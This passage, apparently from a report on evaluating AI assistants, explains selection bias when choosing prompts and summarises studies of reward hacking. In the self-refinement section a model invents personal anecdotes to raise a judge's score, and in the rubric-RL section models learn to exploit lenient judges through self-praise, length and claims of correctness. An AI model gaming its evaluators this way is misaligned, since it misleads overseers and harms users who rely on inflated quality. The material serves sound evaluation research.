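where f is the normal curve and F(z) is the chance that one error falls below z. For twenty versions the result is 1.87 standard errors, so the winner's expected lead over the average version is

1.87 × 0.38 ≈ 0.71 points

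If every version deserves 6.5, the winner will typically score about 7.2.

### When some versions really are better

Now let the versions differ, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points in true quality. The averages vary because of both quality and error, and the two variances add up:

√(0.2² + 0.38²) ≈ 0.43

expected lead = 1.87 × 0.43 ≈ 0.80 points

The real part of the lead depends on how much of the variance comes from quality:

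0.2² / (0.2² + 0.38²) ≈ 0.217

real lead = 0.217 × 0.80 ≈ 0.17 points

The 0.217 is a reliability, like the ICC, but for prompt versions instead of answers. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a version that scores one point above average has an expected quality 0.217 points above average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same result for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions.

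Keeping the top version is still sensible. It has about five chances in six of being better than average, and her scores give no reason to prefer another version. A perfect judge would have gained 0.37 points (1.87 × 0.2), so her gain of 0.17 is nearly half of what was available. Reporting a gain of 0.80 would be a mistake. Confirming a gain of 0.17 would take nearly 400 answers per version, by the earlier formula for detectable differences.

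These figures depend on the assumptions. If true quality had a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected lead would be 1.17 points, of which 0.74 would be real. If a third of the error variance came from constant strictness, which cancels out here, the expected lead among equally good versions would fall from 0.71 to 0.58 points. The quality of the model's answers may also vary from run to run, and if that added random variation of 0.9 points per answer, the 0.71 would rise to 0.89.

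### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the recommended option tends to be worth less than its estimate. The expected shortfall is 0.85 standard errors with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten.

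The optimizer's curse can occur even when errors are correlated or don't follow a bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The chosen option's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the best option's estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is right or too high on average.

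The curse weakens when the options differ more, because an analyst then picks the best one more often. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that it weakens much more slowly than they first calculated. With three options one standard error apart, an analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 they first published.

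Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the average winning bid was $10.01.

### More answers, more raters or more versions

The table applies the same formulas to other plans, keeping the rating error at 1.2 points and the spread in true quality at 0.2. It assumes the raters make independent errors.

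| Versions | Answers per version | Raters | Scores needed | Expected lead | Real part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 600 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 | 800 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 40 | 1 | 200 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Comparing more prompt versions increases the real gain a little and the false gain a lot. Scoring more answers or using more raters increases the real gain but shrinks the apparent one, so a developer who improves her testing in this way should expect less impressive results.

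With 200 scores, she can test twenty versions on ten answers each or five versions on forty each. Both plans give a real gain of about 0.17 points, but the gain looks like 0.80 with the first and 0.32 with the second.

She could also correct the lead by multiplying it by 0.217. This is roughly what Smith and Winkler recommend, which is to pull each estimate towards what one expected beforehand. Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing what to expect. She can estimate the spread in true quality by subtracting the error variance from the variance of her twenty averages, but with only twenty the estimate is rough.

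### Taste and hope

Scoring more answers reduces random error but not the bias from a rater's taste. Suppose the developer likes brisk, confident answers more than the grant officers do. She will overrate the brisker versions on every proposal, and this can change the ranking because she isn't overrating all twenty versions equally.

If this typically makes her averages for different versions 0.3 points too high or too low, the winner's expected lead would be 0.67 points even with unlimited answers, and only 0.21 of that would be real. The calculation with ten answers made her choice look more reliable than it is, because it treated the whole 1.2-point error as independent noise on each answer, when some of it is taste.

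The different tastes of several raters would partly cancel out, but the developer's taste has also shaped the prompts being scored.

Expecting improvement can also bias the scores, as it did in some of the clinical trials. If the developer gave every new version 0.3 points more than the original prompt for answers of the same quality, this wouldn't change which new version won, but it would inflate the winner's gain over the original. With twenty new versions no better than the original, the gain she reported would average 0.71 + 0.3, or about one point. If her hopes rose with each revision, later versions would also be more likely to win.

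Successful blinding would remove the 0.3 points but not the 0.71, because a blinded rater's errors are also sometimes lucky.

### Overfitting in model selection

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they choose settings for a learning algorithm. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) used 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each to tune a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. They adjusted its settings step by step to reduce the estimated error. The estimated error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the settings began to fit quirks of each dataset's 64 examples.

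They also compared a simple classifier with a more flexible one on 13 standard datasets. The flexible one had more settings to tune and usually did better on the score used for tuning, but significantly worse on new data for most of the datasets. On the heart disease data, its error rate on new cases was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple one. A long prompt with many adjustable instructions may carry a similar risk.

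Some researchers choose a classifier's settings using all their data before splitting it into training and test sets. Cawley and Talbot found that this inflated the results on all 13 datasets, by up to 1.2 percentage points. The bias was often as large as the difference between competing algorithms. In another common procedure, the bias most favoured the classifiers with the least reliable tuning, so it could change the classifiers' ranking as well as their scores.

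Their analysis also shows that the best score for choosing a version can be wrong on average. A judge that always scores two points too low can still pick the best prompt, but erratic scoring could lead to the wrong choice even if the errors average out to zero. The developer might therefore use a consistent AI judge to choose the version, if it is equally harsh on all of them, and rely on people to estimate how good the chosen version is.

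### How a held-out set wears out

The usual remedy is a held-out set, which is test material not used in development. The developer could set ten proposals aside, choose a version using the other ten, and score the winner once on the ten set aside. Its expected lead on those would be the real 0.17 points, because luck on the first ten doesn't carry over. A single test is still imprecise, with an error of 0.38 points in each version's average.

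The held-out scores become less reliable if the result disappoints her and she goes back to revise the prompt. Suppose she tests each of twenty equally good versions on the held-out proposals and reports the best. That version will again look 0.71 points better than average, because she has used the held-out set to choose it. This happens even if she never reads the answers or copies anything from the proposals, since each decision to keep or drop a version because of its held-out score depends partly on luck.

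Choosing which examples to count makes this far worse. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) shows that a developer who can freely choose which 10 of 200 examples to count could report no errors while the true error rate approaches 90%. She should therefore finalize the set of held-out proposals before she sees any answers to them.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to slow the loss of reliability that comes from reusing held-out data. A program keeps the held-out data hidden from the developer. When she asks about a version, the program compares the version's average score on her working set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, the program repeats the working-set average, so she learns almost nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it gives her the held-out average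 with some random noise added. The program can give only a limited number of these noisy answers before she needs new data.

In one demonstration, the labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. Repeated use of an ordinary held-out set produced an apparent accuracy of over 60%, while the reusable set correctly gave about 50%.

The method needs far more data than the developer has. With ten proposals, the threshold would have to be well above 0.38 points to avoid constant false alarms, and the added noise would hide a real difference of 0.2. The method also requires keeping the held-out scores secret from the person who designs the prompts, which is impossible if she gives the scores herself.

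### Why famous benchmarks held up

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of reuse had led to overfitting on two popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and gains on the old test sets came with even larger gains on the new ones. If the gains had come from exploiting the old test sets, they should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

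In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants could repeatedly check their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking was based on separate data. The two sets of scores usually agreed well, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The size of the test sets explains much of this. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the standard error for a model that is right 90% of the time is only 0.3 percentage points. Even if their errors were independent, the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about one percentage point above its true accuracy. Their errors on the same images are probably correlated, which reduces the effect further, as Smith and Winkler showed for estimates that share an error. Successive generations of models differed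 by much more than one percentage point. By contrast, the developer's standard error of 0.38 points is nearly twice the spread in true quality among her versions.

Other people had also labelled the images, so someone designing a classifier couldn't count a cat as a dog because a new version classified it as one. A developer who scores her own assistant can change her standards to fit a new version's answers without noticing, on held-out proposals as well as on the old ones.

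### Tests on prompts and agents

Hu and Tang measured the effect of sample size. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks with known answers. In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a selection set. With 16 selection items, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the selection set than on 600 held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

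Overfitting was especially misleading when the starting prompt was already good. The table shows gains in percentage points for such prompts in sorting questions by type and sorting bank customers' queries. Hu and Tang tested their own loop and GEPA, a widely used program in which a model studies failures and rewrites the prompt.

| Method and task | Reported, 16 items | Real | Reported, 256 items | Real |
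|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, questions | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, bank queries | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, questions | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

GEPA's actual performance was no worse with 16 items than with 256, perhaps because the smaller set let it try many more prompts for the same cost. So a small set can be good enough for finding a better prompt but useless for measuring the improvement.

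Keeping a version that scored high by luck can also block later progress. If the current prompt's score is 0.7 points too high, a new one that is really 0.3 points better will usually seem worse. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, although they could not establish how much progress it prevented. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't improve the final results, and one that used a statistical test lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on the question task. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 fresh items measured progress better. It removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

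Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found similar overstatement where AI judges supplied much of the score. They used GEPA to improve the two prompts of an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose among seven candidates, but by 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics.

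Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to the small sample and the noisy judges rather than to memorisation. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorised questions and answers from the training tasks, but even on those exact questions it beat the original by only 0.090. Part of the gap arose because the original prompt happened to score 0.03 lower on the 24 tasks than on the 500.

The kind of feedback also mattered. When GEPA received separate comments on each criterion, the gains carried over to new tasks. When it received only one overall number, performance on new tasks fell slightly. Each result came from only two runs. A developer who records only a total out of 10 may lose information that would help her write a better prompt.

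Tuning often produces real gains. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that the chosen prompt typically beat the average candidate by 1.7 points on new examples. Small samples can hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 new ones.

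New examples from the same source may still be too similar to the old ones. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimised prompt can do well on such examples and then fail on related but different tasks. For the charity, testing on proposals from last year's funding round might not show how the assistant will handle a new programme.

Most of these experiments used answer keys or fixed AI judges, so they provide little evidence about a judge who also designed the prompt. Scoring new proposals would remove the luck, but the developer's taste and hopes would still affect the scores. She could instead ask three colleagues to score the original prompt and the winner, blind, on 40 new proposals. If their errors were independent, they could detect a difference of about 0.3 points. She should expect a difference of only 0.17, so she probably still couldn't tell whether the winner is better.

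### When the tuned prompt is itself a grader

A developer might try to avoid these problems by using an AI judge and letting software improve its prompt. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested this at RAND, a US research organisation, in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They compared several ways of instructing AI graders, using student essays, biology answers, attempts to order DNA and responses to harmful requests, all graded by experts.

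The simplest method gave the model the original rubric in a single prompt. Another used DSPy, a software framework that rewrites a prompt and keeps the changes that reduce grading errors on a validation set. Expert grades were scarce, so the researchers made an artificial set of graded answers. GPT-4.1 wrote answers intended to deserve particular scores, a second model checked the scores, and an expert corrected the errors they found.

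The optimised prompts had larger errors than the plain rubric in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test, although four of those 19 were nearly ties. On the essays, GPT-4o's average error rose from 12% of the scale to 33%.

Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimiser overfitted the artificial answers, which probably differed from real ones. They did not test this explanation, and some of the failures look cruder than ordinary overfitting. On the DNA task, four models had exactly the same average error, which could happen if the new prompt made them all give nearly every attempt the same grade. A larger artificial set would make the choice of prompt depend less on luck, but it wouldn't make the answers more realistic. Dev and colleagues recommend using the plain rubric unless evidence from the relevant field shows that a more complex method works better.

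## Essays rewritten repeatedly to suit the model that grades them

GEPA and similar programs use scores to choose between prompts. In iterative self-refinement, a language model revises the writing itself: one copy of the model grades a draft and suggests improvements, another copy rewrites it, and the cycle repeats. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether rising grades in such a loop mean better writing in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, but their controls make the experiment worth describing in detail.

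### One model as author and judge

The researchers started with 23 personal essays people wrote for college applications. The same model played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. Both roles received a human-written rubric with four criteria: style, depth of reflection, detail, and conventions (grammar, punctuation and editing). The judge wrote feedback and gave scores out of 10 for each criterion and for the whole essay. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original.

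The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds of the conversation the author and the judge could see. They set this independently to one or three for each role, which made four settings and 92 chains of revisions per model.

To find out whether the essays really improved, Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three randomly chosen annotators scored each version with the same rubric. No annotator scored two versions from the same chain, so none could credit a version for improving on the previous one. If each annotator's error was about 1.2 points, as the intelligence reports suggest for one rater, the average of 69 scores (23 essays with three annotators each) would be off by about 0.14 points.

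### Higher grades for essays that got no better

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and levelled off, while the annotators' scores stalled and fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. The gap opened only after the revisions began, so the judge was not simply generous by a fixed amount.

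Conventions was the only criterion on which both the judge and the annotators saw continued improvement. On the other three, the annotators saw no further progress after the first round or thought the last few versions were worse.

With GPT-4 the gap was smaller. The annotators' scores lagged behind the judge's for the middle versions but rose again for the later ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to show this.

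The paper prints one full chain for each model. The table averages the judge's scores for the separate criteria. In these samples, the judge also scored a fifth criterion, originality.

| Version | GPT-3.5 sample | GPT-4 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Revision 1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Revision 2 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Revision 3 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Revision 4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Revision 5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

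In the GPT-3.5 sample, revision 3 appears identical to revision 2, although the author was told not to just copy the essay. The judge still lowered the detail score from 9 to 7, so some of the change in scores between rounds is noise.

The GPT-4 sample shows a different problem. The original essay gave general advice about happiness, and the judge asked for personal examples. GPT-4 invented a lonely semester "during my college years", and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. It then invented a cheerful lawyer friend called Lisa, and the score rose to 10. The rubric had no criterion for truth, and an annotator who saw only the finished essay couldn't have known that the stories were made up. The annotators scored independently of the judge but used the same rubric, so invented stories may also explain some of the late recovery in GPT-4's human scores. The charity's grant assistant could also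 invent details if its prompt requires evidence, and a rater would notice only by checking each answer against the proposal.

### The same judge without the conversation

The most important control was a second AI judge. It used the same model and rubric but scored each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores didn't influence later revisions. For GPT-3.5, these scores stayed close to the annotators'.

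GPT-3.5 could therefore score the essays much as people did when it was given only the essays. This makes ordinary self-preference, which researchers looked for in the olympiad gradings, an unlikely explanation for the gap, because it would have inflated these scores too. The selection effect can't explain the gap either, because the author kept every revision whatever its score, so no version survived through a lucky grade.

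Something about the conversation must have mattered, but it was not simply its length. The table summarises the four settings for GPT-3.5.

| | Author saw one round | Author saw three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge saw one round** | Clear gap between judge and people | No significant gap |
| **Judge saw three rounds** | No significant gap | Largest gap |

Scores were clearly inflated only when both roles saw the same history, and in that case more history made the inflation worse. If the amount of history alone were decisive, showing one role three rounds and the other one round should have inflated scores more than showing both a single round, but it did not.

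This result also counts against the simplest explanation, that the judge gives higher scores when it sees its advice followed. A judge that saw three rounds could do that regardless of what the author saw. But each setting had only 23 essays, so there may still be a gap even though it wasn't statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues offer two explanations. As the conversation grows, the instructions that separate the roles make up less of what the model reads, so author and judge may drift towards the same misreading of the rubric. Author and judge are also the same model, so they may share shortcuts, with the author making edits that only look like improvements and the judge scoring them as real ones.

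The experiment tests neither mechanism directly. Testing the second would require different models as author and judge, which the researchers didn't try. Shared shortcuts also can't fully explain the result, because the judge without the conversation was the same model and presumably had the same weaknesses.

### Keeping only the revisions the model prefers

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in six models over ten rounds of revision. The tasks were translating into English from four languages (including Yoruba and Igbo), solving maths problems, and writing a text that included about thirty given concepts. Here the model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the previous one, so scores that were too high by chance could accumulate.

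A program estimated the true quality of most of the translations by comparing them with a reference translation. One graduate student also checked 50 Yoruba translations per model from before the first round and after the tenth. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its translations by an average of 8.1 points at first and 14.6 after ten rounds. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations.

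One sentence described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's first version referred to "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11, where 0 is perfect. Two revisions later, the phrase was "non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 gave this version a perfect score, while the human rater still gave it −11.

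As with the essays, the surface did improve. A separate automatic measure found that the translations became more fluent and easier to understand.

The models in this study were given only the latest round, so overrating can grow without a long shared history. Selection probably contributed to it. In another test, Xu and colleagues had models generate several translations and pick the one they scored highest. LLaMA2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average, but overrated the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9, another example of the optimizer's curse. Training on such choices can build the error into the model, as in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), where the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%.

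Self-refinement helped where mistakes were easy to see. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required concept rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, although the model's own estimate rose faster. Translations also improved when the feedback came from a program with access to the reference translation.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, but related work suggests that the conversation still affects how models rate work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, and found that models often rate the same work higher when it appears as their own earlier reply than when a user presents it in a new conversation. Telling a model who wrote the work made little difference.

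A new conversation doesn't guarantee a good review, however. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. Each score combined the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there. The fresh session therefore had no clear advantage over a single review in the original session, and its reviews missed nearly three quarters of the errors.

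The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over the single review. The revised paper withdraws that claim because the advantage came from one of three runs and the records of another run could not be verified.

Rewriting a prompt can produce the same false progress as rewriting an essay. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program for improving prompts detected that the judge favoured certain keywords, and it added an instruction to open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) reports that the judge's pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

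### When people do the revising

In *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), the judge was again an AI model, GPT-4.1, but people decided what to change. Forty-eight students revised short argumentative essays with one of three kinds of help. One group got a total score and general comments, and another got a rubric with a score for each criterion. The third used iRULER, a tool that also explains each score and suggests edits for reaching a higher level.

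Essays improved by 31 points out of 100 with iRULER, 24 with the plain rubric and 16 with general comments when the judge scored them using the rubric. When GPT-4.1 scored the same essays without the rubric, the gains were 27, 19 and 16. The gains shrank by four or five points for the two groups that had seen the rubric and barely changed for the other group, so part of the first two groups' advantage may come from fitting the rubric, though most of their gain remains.

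Two experienced writing tutors scored 96 of the essays without knowing that there were different kinds of help. They agreed closely with the judge on the total score (a weighted kappa of 0.88), but less on individual criteria, from 0.73 for language use down to 0.53 for content. In the essay experiment, too, people and the judge agreed most about grammar.

The tutors' scores make it unlikely that most of the improvement exists only in the judge's scores. Still, the reported gains are based on the judge's scores, and the full set of essays included some that students revised without AI help. The judge and the tutors could agree closely across such a mixed set even if the judge slightly favoured one kind of help.

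The students could reject bad suggestions, and Bai and colleagues scored the finished essays separately from the revising. Either could explain why the scores held up better than GPT-3.5's. One student complained that the tool kept producing longer text but "there's no content that's being added".

### When the model also writes the rubric

People wrote the rubrics in both essay studies. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduces GER-Eval, a method for testing what happens when models write their own rubrics. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for judging conversations, answers to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Most of the criteria resembled ones people had written for the same tasks.

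To measure consistency, the researchers had each model apply its own rubric twice, once with worked examples and once without. Only 8 of the 20 correlations between the two sets of scores were above 0.8, though the researchers call the consistency strong. GPT-4o gave the same biomedical scores 92% of the time, compared with only 41% for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o was consistent, but when it used the human-written rubric, its scores for biomedical summaries correlated only weakly with people's scores (0.14 to 0.30, compared with about 0.8 for conversations). Models that shared a model-written rubric also disagreed with one another about biomedical summaries, with no ICC above 0.2, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 for conversations.

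A developer who asks a model for a rubric may therefore get sensible-looking criteria that another model applies quite differently. The risk seems greatest where judging requires specialist knowledge, as it often does with grant proposals. The five models are now old, so current ones may do better.

### A designer who scores and revises in one sitting

The charity's developer is in a similar position to the judge that saw the conversation. If she asks for a clearer alternative and the next answer contains one, she may score it on whether the assistant followed her request rather than whether the advice improved. She can't clear her memory the way opening a new conversation clears a model's history, so the closest substitute for the judge that scored each essay alone is a colleague who hasn't seen the earlier versions.

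The essay experiment also suggests a stricter way to use a panel, in which no rater reads both the old and new answers to the same proposal, since the old one can influence how the rater judges the new one. With ten proposals and six raters, each rater could read one answer per proposal, five old and five new, and every answer would still get three scores. However, differences in the raters' strictness would no longer cancel out on each proposal, only roughly across the whole set.

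She should also look at what changed between versions. If the later answers are smoother but give the same recommendations for the same reasons, she has reason to doubt a rising score. Most of the real improvement in GPT-3.5's essays came in the first round, which is a reason to get an outside opinion early, though the best number of rounds for grant advice could be quite different.

None of these studies measured a person who both designs a system and scores it, so they don't show how large her own bias is. Unlike one model playing both roles, she differs from the assistant and may spot weaknesses that a copy of it would miss, although her own taste has shaped its prompt.

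## Models trained to raise a rubric score

In the essay experiment, GPT-3.5 rewrote its drafts, but the model itself stayed the same. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, developers use rubric scores to train a model to write answers that score higher. Some of the training runs described below scored about 150,000 answers, far too many for people to read, so an AI judge applied the rubric. With that many answers, there were many more chances for one to score well because of a mistake by the judge or a gap in the rubric than when a developer tries twenty prompts.

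### How a score changes the model

Training repeats five steps:

1. A program picks a prompt, such as a medical question, that has its own rubric. These rubrics often have 20 to 30 criteria, each with a weight.
2. The model writes several answers to the prompt, usually 8 or 16.
3. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer.
4. The program adds up the weights of the criteria an answer met and divides by the total weight. The result, from 0 to 1, is the answer's reward.
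5. The program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and answers with below-average rewards become less likely.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. An answer that meets the first and third gets (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If four other answers get 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.21. The usual training method, called GRPO, converts each reward into

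advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantages here are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the model learns only from the first and last answers.

Only score differences within the group affect training, so a judge that gives every answer 0.1 too much does no harm. But if it gives the extra 0.1 only to answers with headings, the model learns to use headings.

### The case for rubric rewards

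*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric rewards with the simpler method of having an AI judge give each answer one overall rating. It reports that the best version of its rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so 31% would raise a score of 0.30 to about 0.39. The science gain is smaller but in one way more convincing, because the test is scored against an answer key, which persuasive writing can't influence. An earlier version of the paper also found that rubric rewards matched or beat rewards based on reference answers written by experts.

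Even *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which is mainly about the failures of rubric training, contains evidence for it. Training Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, with rubrics in four domains raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 41.1 to 44.7, but its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 62.6. On writing tasks, two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every pair where they had a clear preference.

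### A judge that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the training judge makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three more advanced models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to score answers to 300 test prompts. The panel's scores were not used in training.

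At each check, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

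The medical models' HealthBench scores followed the same pattern as the panel's marks. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, credited something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, if the charity's rubric asked for an alternative and a reason for rejecting it, a judge making the first kind of mistake might give full credit to an answer that only named the alternative. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in almost the same proportions.

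Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on rewards from an AI judge and planted a known bias by adding 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged. Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of bias and task, beginning between steps 68 and 478. The model learned a bias sooner when the feature often appeared in good answers anyway.

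Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A similar bias can arise without anyone adding it deliberately. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge sometimes gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. Late in one run, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the scores could no longer be used to rank them.

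### A rubric that leaves out what matters

A judge can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer. If quality and scores are on the same scale, the error splits into two parts:

score − quality = (score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − quality)

Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9, a careful reader using the same rubric would give it 0.7, and a doctor would say it deserves 0.5. A perfect judge would also give it 0.7, removing the first 0.2 of the error. The other 0.2 would remain, because the rubric doesn't deduct points for a false statement that no criterion mentions.

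Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by asking the same panel to compare answers from the untrained model and the medical model trained with the stronger judge, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness, as the answers had nearly tripled in length. This pattern fits the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to criteria that an answer could meet by including something and only 9% to avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong.

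The 78.4% probably overstates the harm, because the panel still had general criteria when it judged without the rubric. It was instructed to rate conciseness as one of five qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The effect was also smaller on HealthBench questions. There the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where both comparisons had a winner, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

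Training with the stronger judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Quality still fell even though the panel, when it applied the rubric, agreed that the trained model scored higher.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same split using criteria that physicians had written. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times on medical prompts, with Doubao-mini as the judge. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers to HealthBench questions in two ways. "Coverage" used detailed criteria for each question, similar to those in training. "Appropriateness" used criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. These criteria were not used in training.

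Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge scored both, so the fall can't be due to a generally harsher judge. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long answer.

### Why easy points can replace a hard decision

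A rubric may have problems besides missing criteria. When a program adds up the points, a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its key recommendation if it also named a relevant item.

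The charity's developer could test her own rubric the same way, by deleting the recommendation from a good answer and seeing whether the score falls.

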